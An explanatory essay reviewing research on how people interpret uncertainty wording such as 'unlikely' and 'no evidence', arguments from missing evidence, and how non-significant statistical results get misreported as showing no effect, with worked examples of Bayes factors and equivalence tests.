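Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, measured probability, attention and choice separately. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes an outcome with a probability below 33% as "unlikely". The researchers compared this IPCC term with "a small probability" and also tested matching phrases for other levels of probability.

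In two samples, 196 American online workers and 198 British students gave similar probability estimates for the positive and negative phrases, except in the middle of the scale, where the British students gave a higher estimate for "evenly likely" than for "about as likely as not". In other experiments, people thought the negative phrases fitted better with reasons why an event would not happen.

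The researchers then asked 55 people to play a landslide expert. Each made 48 decisions about whether to evacuate an area after reading a forecast. At every level of probability, they evacuated more often when the wording was positive. With the positive wording, they failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6% of decisions and evacuated unnecessarily in 31%. With the negative wording, the figures were 11% and 17%.

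The positive wording therefore led to more mistakes, but also to higher scores. A correct evacuation earned 20 points, an unnecessary one lost 5, and failing to evacuate before a landslide lost 50. Under these rules, evacuating gives a higher score on average whenever the probability of a landslide is above about 7%. If an unnecessary evacuation had also lost 50 points, the same decisions would have led to lower scores with the positive wording. The game is good evidence that wording affects choices, but which wording leads to better choices depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

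### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, extended this work in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first, 301 people in the UK estimated the probability that a phrase conveyed and chose a reason to complete a flood forecast, such as "it is far from the river". They also judged whether a scientist who used the phrase about a 3°C temperature rise in a televised discussion agreed with the other scientists.

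| Phrase | Average estimate of probability | Chose a reason against the flood | Thought the scientist disagreed with the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Unlikely" | 19% | 91% | 53% |
| "The likelihood is low" | 18% | 86% | 35% |
| "A small probability" | 15% | 43% | 26% |
| "A small possibility" | 15% | 21% | 22% |

The small differences in estimated probability could easily be due to chance, unlike the differences in the reasons people chose. In the second experiment, with 481 people, "unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability (24%) than "a small possibility" (19%). Yet 97% chose a reason against the flood after "unlikely", compared with only 20% after "a small possibility". A phrase can therefore direct attention away from an event while conveying a higher probability of it.

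The effects on other judgements were less consistent. In the fifth experiment, 802 people read an IPCC forecast about global warming reaching 3°C. On average, they thought 42 out of 100 scientists would agree that this was "unlikely", and 59 that there was "a small probability" of it. The average for "10–33%" was 62, close to that for the positive phrase, "a small probability". But the wording made no detectable difference to how concerned people were, contrary to what Juanchich and colleagues had expected.

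In the sixth experiment, with 873 people, the wording did affect concern. It also affected perceived agreement about temperature when the forecast assumed low greenhouse gas emissions, but had no significant effect when the forecast assumed high emissions. For winter rainfall, the wording had a significant overall effect only on concern.

The results on agreement have another possible interpretation. Someone who expects warming to exceed 3°C may think most scientists would reject the statement that this is "unlikely", and so give a low number for agreement without thinking that scientists disagree with one another. The sixth experiment fits this interpretation, since the wording mattered most for temperature forecasts lower than people already expected.

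"No evidence that the drug helps" might not pass Teigen and Brun's test for negative phrases as clearly as "unlikely" does. Someone asked to finish "There is no evidence that the drug helps, because…" could write "it does nothing" or "nobody has tested it", and only the first is a reason to think the drug does not help.

### What the choice of words reveals

Psychologists have often treated framing effects as irrational. Patients are more willing to accept a treatment with "an 80% survival rate" than one with "a 20% mortality rate", though the two descriptions are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, object that patients also learn something from the speaker's choice of description, because speakers do not choose at random.

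Let C be a claim that matters to the listener. The argument assumes only that a speaker is more likely to choose wording A over wording B if C is true. Hearing A then makes C more probable than hearing B does. For example, suppose that people call a glass "half full" 70% of the time if it was empty earlier and 30% of the time if it was full, and otherwise call it "half empty". If the two histories were equally probable, hearing "half full" raises the probability that the glass was empty from 50% to 70%. The two wordings describe the same amount of water, but they give the listener different evidence about whether the glass was empty or full earlier.

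Sher and McKenzie think there is strong evidence that speakers reveal relevant information in this way when they describe a single proportion, such as a survival rate. They are less sure that this explains people's choices between gambles, such as whether to save 200 of 600 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving them all.

"No evidence that the drug helps" and "no evidence that the drug harms" mean different things, but both are true when nobody has tested the drug. A speaker's choice between them may show which effect people expected or which one the speaker wants to discuss, so a reader who responds to that choice is not necessarily making a mistake.

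Readers can also notice an implied message without accepting it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which literally assert equality but treat boys as the standard. Most of the 1,593 American adults in the experiments read a short report containing three such sentences, with the two groups in one order or the other, and then had to choose which group was naturally more skilled.

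In the first experiment, the researchers also asked participants which part of the report had most influenced their answer. Among the 29% who did not point to the sentences about equality, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard, and 35% did when girls were. The gap was much smaller among those who did point to those sentences, at 51% and 29%. In a separate test, those who pointed to the sentences were about as good as the others at detecting the implied message, so Holmes and colleagues infer that they noticed it and discounted it because it matched a stereotype. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect.

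When the children were from Montana and Wyoming, there was no stereotype to resist, and both kinds of reader responded to the wording in much the same way. Overall, 65% chose Montana when it was the standard, and 43% chose it when Wyoming was the standard.

Another experiment used reports about children from two Canadian provinces, Alberta and Manitoba, and included a group who read no report. In that group, 73% thought the Albertans were better at maths. The figure was 58% among people who read that Manitobans did as well as Albertans, and 45% among people who read that Albertans did as well as Manitobans. Both reports moved people towards equality, as their literal content should have, but the order of the names affected how far. People convinced that the groups were equal would have had to guess, so about 50% of them would have chosen the Albertans. The figure was above 50% with the first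 wording and below it with the second.

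## How do people judge reports of missing evidence?

People mostly give sensible answers when psychologists describe a failed search and ask what follows from it, but many misread the short summaries of weak or missing evidence that health researchers give them. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers told people and how they marked the answers.

### Arguments from missing evidence

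Few people would object to the argument "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects", although logic textbooks traditionally treat such arguments from ignorance as mistakes. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, tested what makes them convincing. Participants read invented dialogues in which one character tried to persuade another, for instance that a drug had no side effects. Participants found the argument more convincing when 50 studies had found nothing than when one had, and when the other character already leaned towards the conclusion. They found it less convincing than the opposite kind of argument, that a drug is toxic because somebody observed a toxic effect.

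Probability theory predicts the effects of the number of studies and of prior belief. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) explains that the preference for positive arguments is reasonable only for some kinds of test. Suppose that half of 200 drugs are toxic, and that a test detects 70% of the toxic drugs and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

1. The test is positive for 70 toxic drugs and 10 safe ones, so a positive result is right 70 times out of 80, or 87.5% of the time.
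2. It is negative for 30 toxic drugs and 90 safe ones, so a negative result is right 90 times out of 120, or 75% of the time.

If the test detected 90% of toxic drugs and raised false alarms for 30% of safe ones, the two percentages would swap. If there are equal numbers of toxic and safe drugs and the test is better than guessing, a positive result is more trustworthy than a negative one whenever the test misses toxic drugs more often than it raises false alarms. Oaksford and Hahn argue that many clinical and psychological tests miss more often than they raise false alarms. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast raises false alarms more often than it misses fires, so it is more trustworthy when it is silent.

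The 2004 experiment covered only two topics, so Hahn and colleagues tried four more with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University. In one dialogue, Adam is fairly convinced that privatising public transport is beneficial. Brenda tells him that he can be certain, because she has read an interview in which members of a research body said so. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced Adam should now be. The researchers varied three features of the dialogues, and each had a statistically significant effect.

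| What the researchers varied | Average rating | Average rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the evidence | More reliable: 5.58 | Less reliable, such as a street interview: 3.21 |
| Direction of the argument | Positive: 4.53 | Negative: 4.27 |
| Adam's earlier opinion | "Fairly convinced": 4.47 | "Sort of believed": 4.32 |

The source mattered far more than any other factor. But this experiment is less informative about missing evidence than the drug arguments are, because the argument in the negative version of the transport dialogue was that privatisation is not beneficial. That sounds more like evidence against a benefit than a failure to find one.

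We also cannot treat the ratings as probabilities. Adam leaned towards the claim before Brenda spoke, yet participants thought a less reliable source should leave him only 3.21 out of 10 convinced. They may have rated Brenda's argument on its own, or thought that weak support should make Adam less confident, as in the weak evidence effect. The ratings agree in direction with the Bayesian account, but Hahn and colleagues did not compare them with calculated posteriors.

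A sceptic could reply that the real fallacy is a different argument, in which a lack of evidence against something is supposed to show that it exists, such as that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hahn and colleagues answer with the example of a staff picnic. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming, and the organiser says that Smith hasn't said he isn't. If nobody has replied to the invitation, you learn nothing from this, but if everybody has replied, Smith must be coming.

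Between these extremes the argument has intermediate strength. Suppose that Smith is as likely to come as not, and that half of the staff have replied, whatever their plans. Smith is certain not to have refused if he is coming, and has a 50% chance of not having refused if he isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the probability that he is coming rises to 67%. If 90% of the staff had replied, it would rise to 91%. (In practice, an organiser who had an acceptance from Smith would simply say so, and the roundabout answer suggests that Smith has not replied.)

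Hahn and colleagues tested arguments from missing evidence on 72 undergraduates, using a library catalogue, hospital notes, a train timetable and newspaper reports of a secret treaty. Each student saw one version of each topic. Students gave an average rating of 6.16 out of 10 to the argument that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as absent. They gave 4.0 to the argument that it was not on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as present. On every topic, they rated both kinds of argument as weaker than direct positive evidence.

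The form of an argument from ignorance therefore does not determine how strong people find it. Hahn and colleagues attribute the weakness of the argument for ghosts to our low confidence that any test could detect them and the low prior probability that they exist. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) applies the same approach to other textbook fallacies, such as begging the question.

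### Was the search good enough?

*The Use of “No Evidence” Statements in Public Health* (Cummings, 2015) tested the phrase "no evidence" more directly, using a postal questionnaire that 879 members of the public completed. Participants read short passages about health risks. In one, a committee of experts reviewed trials of a new asthma drug on several thousand people and concluded that there was no evidence that the drug was unsafe. Participants said whether the drug was safe, choosing "yes", "no" or "don't know". Cummings counted "yes" as inferring "it is safe" from "no evidence that it is unsafe".

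The passages varied in whether researchers had done enough work for the evidence to have emerged if the claim were true, which Cummings calls the "closure" of the knowledge base. They also varied in how thoroughly somebody had examined the existing evidence. The table gives the percentage of people who accepted the inference in each case. Scrapie is a brain disease of sheep, and BSE is a related disease of cattle.

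| Enough research? | Thorough examination? | Invented case | Real case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Asthma drug: 68.4% | Scrapie infecting people: 71.4% |
| Yes | No | Food additive: 33% | Genetically modified food: 17.6% |
| No | Yes | Source of food poisoning: 16.6% | Swine flu vaccine: 25.3% |
| No | No | Chemicals from a drug factory: 10.3% | BSE infecting people: 20% |

Most people accepted the inference only when both conditions held. Their written comments suggest they had noticed the right facts. One man compared BSE with asbestosis, which can appear 30 years after exposure, and asked how anyone could know the incubation period of a human form of the disease so soon. Others pointed out that the scientist who vouched for genetically modified food had not studied the evidence. *Public health reasoning* (Cummings, 2013) reports that age, gender and education made no difference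 to people's judgements.

Cummings suggests that people accepted so few of the other inferences because double negatives are hard to process. In earlier studies of reasoning, people accepted one kind of valid inference about 75% of the time, but only 40–50% of the time when they had to cancel out two negatives. This difficulty cannot explain the drop by itself, because the asthma passage also involved a double negative, and more than two thirds of people still inferred "the drug is safe" from "no evidence that the drug is unsafe".

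A simpler explanation comes from probability. A reporter will know of a harm only if research has revealed it and the reporter has read that research. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time when done well and 30% when done badly. The chance of detecting a real harm is then 81% if both steps are done well, 27% if one is done badly and 9% if both are. If the prior probability of harm were 50% and there were no false alarms, a report of "no evidence" would lower it to 16%, 42% or 48% respectively. Doing either step badly therefore removes most of the reassurance, which is roughly the pattern in the table.

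The real cases fit this pattern less well. More people accepted the inference about BSE than the one about genetically modified food, even though the food passage described much more research. Each combination of conditions had only one real and one invented case, so people's opinions about the topic could have affected the result. Many participants presumably also knew that BSE had later infected people.

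Each percentage is also based on fewer than 879 people, because there were three versions of the questionnaire and each person completed only one (Cummings, 2014). The passages about missing evidence were mixed with others about different kinds of argument.

It is harder to tell what people believed when they did not accept an inference. Cummings counted "don't know" as a failure to draw it, so people who suspended judgement about the food additive were grouped with those who thought it was dangerous. "Don't know" is often the best answer when a search is poor. The percentages show that poor searches stopped people from concluding "safe", but not whether people stayed neutral or moved towards "unsafe".

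### Short summaries of uncertain evidence

Health summaries often give readers much less information about the research and who examined it than Cummings's participants received. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, by Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, reports two randomised trials from 2025 that tested summaries of a real study of whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19. The researchers analysed answers from 543 people in the United States and 452 in Norway, none of whom regularly wore glasses.

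The researchers described the overall uncertainty in plain language, in the terms of GRADE (a standard system for rating the certainty of medical evidence) or not at all. Half of the summaries also gave a margin of error. Participants then said how sure they were about the effect of glasses on their chance of getting COVID-19. The table gives the percentage who chose "mixed but more unsure than sure", which the researchers counted as correct.

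| Description of uncertainty | US, no margin of error | US, with margin | Norway, no margin of error | Norway, with margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 22% | 42% | 46% |
| Plain language | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |

When no margin of error was given, plain language raised the share of correct answers from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 42% to 53% in Norway. The American improvement is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 29 percentage points. The Norwegian one could be due to chance, since its interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of 26. In the two trials combined, plain language multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.82 (95% CI 1.16 to 2.88).

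Much of the benefit disappeared when the summary also included a margin of error, because more people then answered "very unsure", which was too doubtful. The researchers counted both "very unsure" and "very sure" as wrong, although people who were "very unsure" about the glasses had misjudged the evidence less badly.

Holst and colleagues also asked people whether they agreed that not enough was known to be sure about the effects. Across the two trials, plain language doubled the odds of correctly agreeing (odds ratio 2.05, 95% CI 1.17 to 3.57), but the effect differed by country. Agreement rose from 67% to 89% in the United States (odds ratio 3.86) but only from 81% to 82% in Norway (odds ratio 1.02), probably because so many people there agreed already. The effect of GRADE language was inconclusive.

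No wording helped people to understand the uncertainty about harms. Only 31% of the Americans and 14% of the Norwegians answered that question correctly.

Another question asked which statement best matched the information about the size of the effect. The correct answer was that glasses might slightly reduce or slightly increase the chance of infection. About 27% of the people who saw the margin of error chose it, compared with 2% of those who did not. People who had not seen the margin had no information about the precision of the result and should have answered "don't know", but fewer than 5% did, and nearly everyone chose a statement about precision instead.

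Descriptions of uncertainty also affected what people planned to do. In Norway, 23% of people who read the basic summary said they would be likely to wear or recommend glasses during a surge of infections. Plain language reduced this share by 14 to 19 percentage points, even though the researchers found no effect on how beneficial people thought the glasses were.

These participants were probably more careful than ordinary readers, because Holst and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the Americans and 9% of the Norwegians for reasons such as answering too quickly or failing attention checks.

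### Reasons for doubt that readers ignored

Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, found even smaller effects. They randomly gave 1,727 German adults one of eight summaries about Oroxil, an invented drug for tinnitus, and analysed the answers of 1,588. The summaries differed only in how they described the uncertainty of the trial results.

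Among people who read "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus", 15% thought the benefit was proven, compared with 11% of those who read "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus". The overall difference between the two groups' answers could easily be due to chance. In both groups, about half thought the drug might help, and nearly 30% thought it was unclear whether it did.

Some summaries also gave one or more reasons for doubt: the studies were small, the participants had all worked in noisy places, or the company had not published all of its studies. Of the people who read two of these reasons, 56% thought the drug might help and 29% thought its benefit was unclear. Of those who read all three, the figures were 47% and 37%. But the figures for people who read only one reason fell in between, and did not differ significantly from those for people who read three. The results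 are therefore weak evidence that readers become more doubtful as they read more reasons for doubt.

The most surprising result is that 63% of the people who learned about the unpublished studies thought that Oroxil had a proven or possible benefit, the same share as among people who read only that more research was needed. A company has more reason to publish good results than bad ones, so missing studies are a reason to trust the published ones less. These readers seem to have drawn no conclusions from a company's silence about its own drug, although participants in other experiments did draw conclusions from a politician's silence about tax reforms.

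Büchter and colleagues suggest that readers do not separate the quality of the evidence from the size of the effect. The summaries gave figures for how many people improved, and these may have seemed reliable simply because they were numbers. The researchers also note that the reasons for doubt came late in the text, when readers may already have formed an opinion.

Stronger contrasts in wording can have an effect. In *Communicating scientific findings with the public*, Hunsberger, Geraci and Vaid (2026) ran two experiments on correcting misconceptions about health. Explanations with tentative phrases such as "evidence suggests" corrected misconceptions, but those with assertive phrases such as "this is proven" did so more effectively, and people found them more convincing. Büchter and colleagues may have found so little difference because "show" and "indicate" are closer in meaning than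 "proven" and "suggests". In Teigen's work, by contrast, people trusted plain statements more than ones with an assurance of certainty, but plain statements are not tentative.

Hunsberger and colleagues measured success by how well people gave up a false belief. That is a good measure when the correction is well established. But when the evidence about a drug is only suggestive, a more convincing phrase would leave people too confident.

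Wording can change how much evidence people think there is. Juanchich and colleagues found that people judged negatively worded forecasts, such as those using "unlikely", to be less evidence-based than positively worded forecasts with about the same probability.

### "There are not enough studies"

The summaries of glasses and of tinnitus drugs all described some evidence of a benefit. But in *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats* (McDowell and Kause, 2021), one group read that the evidence was insufficient. The 1,717 participants, all online workers, learned about two invented drugs for preventing strong allergic reactions. Without the first drug, 50 people in 100 had a reaction, and without the second, 40 did.

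Most participants also saw figures for people who took the drug, given as a single estimate, a range, or two conflicting estimates. The other 418 instead read that "there are not enough studies to estimate the number of people". Everyone then gave a best estimate of how many people in 100 would have a reaction if they took the drug.

About half of the estimates from people who had no figures implied that the drug would prevent at least 20 reactions per 100 people. Nearly a fifth were exactly half the number of reactions given for people without the drug, and another fifth repeated that number. These people also rated the information as less certain and less trustworthy than the other groups did. Yet they were at least as willing as the other groups to take the drug, and slightly more willing than people who saw conflicting estimates.

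Forgetting does not explain this, since three quarters of them could later recall why there were no figures. McDowell and Kause think people assume a drug must work if someone is testing it. They cite a survey in which 39% of Americans believed that the US drug regulator approves only extremely effective drugs.

It can be reasonable to expect some benefit. If someone thinks the first drug has a 40% chance of halving the number of reactions and otherwise does nothing, they should expect 40 reactions instead of 50. But to expect 20 fewer reactions, they would have to think it had an 80% chance of halving them. Most readers had no good reason to be so confident about a drug they had just heard of.

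McDowell and Kause's experiment does not show that the statement about missing studies caused this optimism. Every group that read about the drugs also read a statement about the evidence, so people might have been just as optimistic, or more so, without one. The question also required a number, and some people may have halved the figure in front of them because they had no better guess, much as survey respondents write "50" to mean that they don't know.

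Braithwaite feared that readers would take "no evidence" of a benefit to mean that trials had failed, but these readers made the opposite error. The wording may partly explain this, because "not enough studies" suggests that research has begun but not that it has gone badly.

### Why people seem sensible in some experiments and confused in others

The researchers used different standards of success. Hahn and colleagues required only that average ratings move in the right direction, while Holst and colleagues counted how many individuals chose the one correct answer out of four. The American readers of the plain-language summary also did well by Hahn's standard. Cummings's participants did less well by a stricter standard than the overall pattern suggests, since a third accepted that a food additive was safe because a scientist who had read little of the research said so.

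Comparing versions may also have helped. Each participant rated every version of the dialogues about Adam and Brenda, so it was easy to notice that a research body had replaced a street interview. Readers of the summaries about glasses and tinnitus saw only one version, as people normally do outside experiments. Comparison is not the whole explanation, though, because the students who judged the library catalogue argument also saw only one version, and their ratings still depended on which one they saw.

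Telling people what is wrong with the evidence is not enough either. Büchter and colleagues gave readers specific reasons for doubt, but most readers seem to have disregarded them. In Cummings's passages, the answer depended almost entirely on how good the search was, because readers had little else to go on. Readers of the tinnitus summary could base their answer on an encouraging result and give little weight to the reasons for doubt. People may use facts about a search when they need them to answer a question, but neglect them when a summary gives them something easier to use. That would fit the results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish it.

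### Comparing the phrases directly

None of these experiments compares "no evidence that X", "no evidence either way" and "nobody has studied X" for the same claim. Cummings varied the quality of the search rather than the wording, and McDowell and Kause used a single wording for missing evidence.

A direct test would give each reader one of the three phrases at random, and give a further group no statement about evidence. Everyone would estimate the probability of X and the probability that somebody had searched for evidence. The answers from the group without a statement would show what people believed to begin with. The estimates about searching would show whether "no evidence that X" lowers belief because it implies that somebody has looked.

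If the implied search has a large effect, a few dozen readers per phrase would probably be enough to detect it. But if McDowell and Kause's participants are typical, readers may start well above 50% for "this drug helps". They may start much lower for "this drug causes cancer", so the test would need claims of both kinds.

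## How do non-significant results become claims of no effect?

Many statements of "no evidence" begin with a statistical test. The test assumes a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. It gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result is called significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A non-significant result therefore means that results at least this extreme would occur at least 5% of the time if there were no effect. How strongly it counts against an effect depends on the study's power, which is the probability that the study would reach significance if the effect were real.

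Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against calling trials with non-significant results "negative", because the word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference. Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they recruited 100. That gave them only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by as much as they considered worthwhile. A test with a threshold of 0.05 also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. A non-significant result was therefore about 95% likely whether the treatments differed by that much or not at all, a likelihood ratio of about 1. The investigators nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval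 included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

With 90% power, the trial's likelihood ratio would have been 0.10 divided by 0.95, or about 0.11, and the same result would have been good evidence against a worthwhile difference. Few trials had that much power. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials that were published in a leading medical journal in 1978–9 and had p-values above 0.1. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

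Non-significant results can also add up to strong evidence for an effect. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five had significant results, so anyone who just counted how many trials succeeded would have given up on the drugs. When researchers pooled the trials, they found the treatment reduced deaths by 22%. Altman and Bland say doctors took a long time to appreciate streptokinase because most of the trials had non-significant results.

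We should expect this pattern from small studies of a real effect. *Interpreting Null Findings from Trials of Alcohol Brief Interventions* (Heather, 2014) describes the psychologist Geoff Cumming's simulation of 1,500 experiments, each with 32 people per group and a true effect of half a standard deviation. The p-values ranged from 0.8 to below 0.001, and 48% of the results were non-significant. Two teams running this experiment would disagree about half the time on whether the result was significant.

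### Seven heads in 10, fifty in 100

Suppose someone tosses a coin 10 times and gets 7 heads. A fair coin gives a result at least this uneven (7 or more heads, or 3 or fewer) 34% of the time, so the p-value is 0.34. Another coin lands heads 50 times in 100, an exactly even split, so the p-value is 1. Someone could report either result as "there is no evidence that the coin is biased".

A Bayes factor distinguishes the two results because it compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. If the alternative to a fair coin is a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, then every possible number of heads is equally probable under that alternative.

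1. Seven heads in 10 has a probability of 11.7% if the coin is fair and 1 in 11, or 9.1%, under the alternative. The Bayes factor is 11.7 divided by 9.1, or about 1.3 in favour of fairness.
2. Fifty heads in 100 has a probability of 8.0% if the coin is fair and 1 in 101, or 0.99%, under the alternative. The Bayes factor is about 8.

If each coin had a 50% chance of being fair beforehand, 7 heads in 10 tosses would raise that chance only to 56%, so the result is nearly neutral evidence. Getting 50 heads in 100 tosses would raise it to 89%, which makes that result fairly good evidence that the coin is fair.

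In *There's no evidence that …* (International Association for Statistical Education, 2021), Simon Raper suggests a way to expose this difference. Anyone told that there is "no evidence" for a claim should ask whether there is any evidence that the opposite is true. Someone who has tossed a coin only 10 times has little or no evidence that it is fair, while someone who got 50 heads in 100 tosses has some.

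The answer still depends on what sort of bias the person has in mind. The table shows how strongly each result favours a fair coin over three alternatives. A number below 1 means the result favours the alternative.

| Alternative to a fair coin | 7 heads in 10 | 50 heads in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any probability of heads, all equally likely | 1.3 | 8.0 |
| Lands heads 70% of the time | 0.44 | About 6,100 |
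| Lands heads 55% of the time | 0.70 | 1.7 |

Seven heads in 10 flips are about 2.3 times as likely with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as with a fair one, so "no evidence of bias" is not strictly true in the probabilistic sense. No other bias makes this result more likely, so 2.3 is also the largest factor by which it can favour any biased coin over a fair one. Fifty heads in 100 flips practically rule out a 70% coin, but hardly distinguish a fair coin from a 55% one.

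### How often researchers overstate the result

Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022), in *A review of high impact journals*, read the abstracts of 50 randomised trials with non-significant main results. The trials were published in four leading medical journals after the American Statistical Association's much-cited 2016 statement on interpreting p-values. Twenty-eight abstracts concluded that there was no difference between the treatments. Another 19 said little more than that the difference was not significant, two favoured one of the treatments anyway, and only one acknowledged uncertainty.

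One trial gave 230 people with angina, a type of chest pain, either a procedure to widen their heart arteries or a placebo procedure. Exercise time improved by an average of 16.6 seconds more in people who had the real procedure. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9 seconds less to 42 seconds more, which included the 30-second difference the trial was designed to detect. The abstract nevertheless concluded that the procedure "did not increase exercise time by more than the effect of a placebo".

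Hemming and colleagues did not check whether the other trials' intervals excluded worthwhile effects, so some of the 28 conclusions may have been right. Their review is better evidence that authors rarely justify such conclusions, since only four of the 50 abstracts included any justification.

Researchers have found similar habits in other fields. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined 283 articles that made negative claims. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten journals. Fitzgerald, in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, looked at abstracts in leading economics journals.

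| Survey | What the researchers read | Share claiming no effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hemming and colleagues | Conclusions of 50 trial abstracts | 56% |
| Farrar and colleagues | 63 interpretations in abstracts | 29% |
| Farrar and colleagues | 44 titles | 84% |
| Murphy and colleagues | 599 discussion sections | About 81% |
| Fitzgerald | Economics abstracts reporting a null finding | Over 72% |

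These percentages differ partly because the researchers disagreed about which wordings are mistakes. Farrar and colleagues counted "we did not find an effect" as a claim that there was none, whereas Murphy and colleagues accepted it as correct. Murphy and colleagues did count "the groups were similar" as a mistake. Their coders agreed only 79% of the time on whether a statement was a mistake. When an article contained several statements, Murphy and colleagues chose the one that seemed most revealing, which was often the mistaken one, so their figure of 81% probably overestimates how often psychologists overstate a given result. It is more striking that only about 5% of the articles discussed the possibility of having missed a real effect.

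Hemming and colleagues classed "no evidence of clinical benefit" as a claim of no difference. Farrar and colleagues did the same with "our results provide no evidence that X and Y are different", but put "no strong evidence" in a more cautious category. They also note that Jerzy Neyman, a founder of modern significance testing, preferred to say that a test had found "no evidence against" the null hypothesis. Neyman chose this wording to avoid claiming too much. Researchers now treat almost the same words as an overstatement, presumably because they expect readers to take them to mean "no effect".

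The figure is low for interpretations in abstracts and high for titles, which suggests that authors drop caveats when space is short. An author who writes "suggesting that X is not related to Y" in an abstract will be tempted to shorten it to "X is not related to Y" in the title.

### What happens when others repeat it

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) argue in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, published in PNAS, that the error persists partly because researchers often need to show that an effect is absent or negligible, which an ordinary significance test cannot do.

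A University of Oxford announcement says that the error occurs in about 50% of papers and conference presentations, "according to sources". Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026) attributes this figure to the PNAS article, which gives no percentage of its own but cites two works on the persistence of the error. The figure may come from one of these, a 2019 comment in *Nature* by Amrhein, Greenland and McShane, which reported that about half of 791 articles made the error. The other, a survey by Murphy and colleagues, gives a much higher estimate.

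Tomek told Times Higher Education that "we did not detect a significant difference" often becomes "there was no difference" when later papers summarise the result. A reader objected that scientists can interpret the numbers themselves, and that policing the wording only produces approved stock phrases. Tomek replied that people can check a claim fairly easily in the paper that reports the data, but not once other papers have passed it on. This reply is convincing where readers meet the claim second-hand. It also means that authors who word a result carefully cannot control how others shorten it.

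Heather describes how *Pulse*, a magazine for doctors, reported a trial in English general practices of 756 people who drank too much. Everyone in the trial received an information leaflet and feedback on their drinking. One group also received five minutes of advice, and another was offered 20 minutes of counselling as well. The groups' results did not differ significantly. *Pulse* reported that the leaflet was "just as effective" as the counselling and that doctors should hand it out instead of advising patients to drink less.

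The trial could not show that the leaflet worked, because every group received it. Drinking may have fallen for other reasons, such as people knowing that researchers were watching them. Heather concludes that the trial provided "absence of evidence" that advice adds anything, and not "evidence of absence". But Heather also says that the trial had adequate power to detect an effect. If so, Heather understated the result that *Pulse* had overstated. The result was evidence against a benefit as large as the one the trial was designed to detect, just as any good search that finds nothing is evidence against a claim.

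### Too little data, or a small effect?

A confidence interval is the simplest way to tell an uninformative study from one that has nearly ruled out an important effect. The 95% interval for a coin's probability of heads runs from 35% to 93% after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and from 40% to 60% after 50 heads in 100. The first interval is too wide to support the conclusion that the coin is fair.

*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends including this in the sentence that reports the result. Its example describes an effect with a p-value of 0.12, then adds that the interval "includes values that could still be of practical importance". But intervals help only if authors use them. Of the 50 abstracts that Hemming and colleagues read, 48 reported a confidence interval, but only one had a conclusion that reflected the values inside it. Most authors seem to have checked whether the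 interval included "no difference" and ignored the rest.

Tomek and colleagues propose equivalence testing, which requires researchers to say in advance which effects are too small to matter. In one of their examples, researchers comparing the heart rates of two groups decide that a difference of up to 3 beats per minute is unimportant.

1. They test the hypothesis that the first group's average is higher by more than 3 beats.
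2. They test the hypothesis that it is lower by more than 3 beats.
3. If they can reject both hypotheses, they conclude that any difference is too small to matter.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% risk of error. With two small groups, the ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.28 and the equivalence test also fails, so the data are inconclusive. With more measurements, the difference is still non-significant but the equivalence test succeeds. In a very large study, the difference can be significant and the equivalence test can also succeed, which means the difference is real but negligible.

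Say a coin counts as close enough to fair if its probability of heads is between 40% and 60%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the 90% interval is about 41% to 59%, which falls within those limits, so that coin passes. After 7 heads in 10, the interval is about 39% to 91%, so the result is inconclusive. Neither coin would pass with stricter limits of 45% and 55%. Meeting those would take nearly 300 tosses, even if exactly half were heads.

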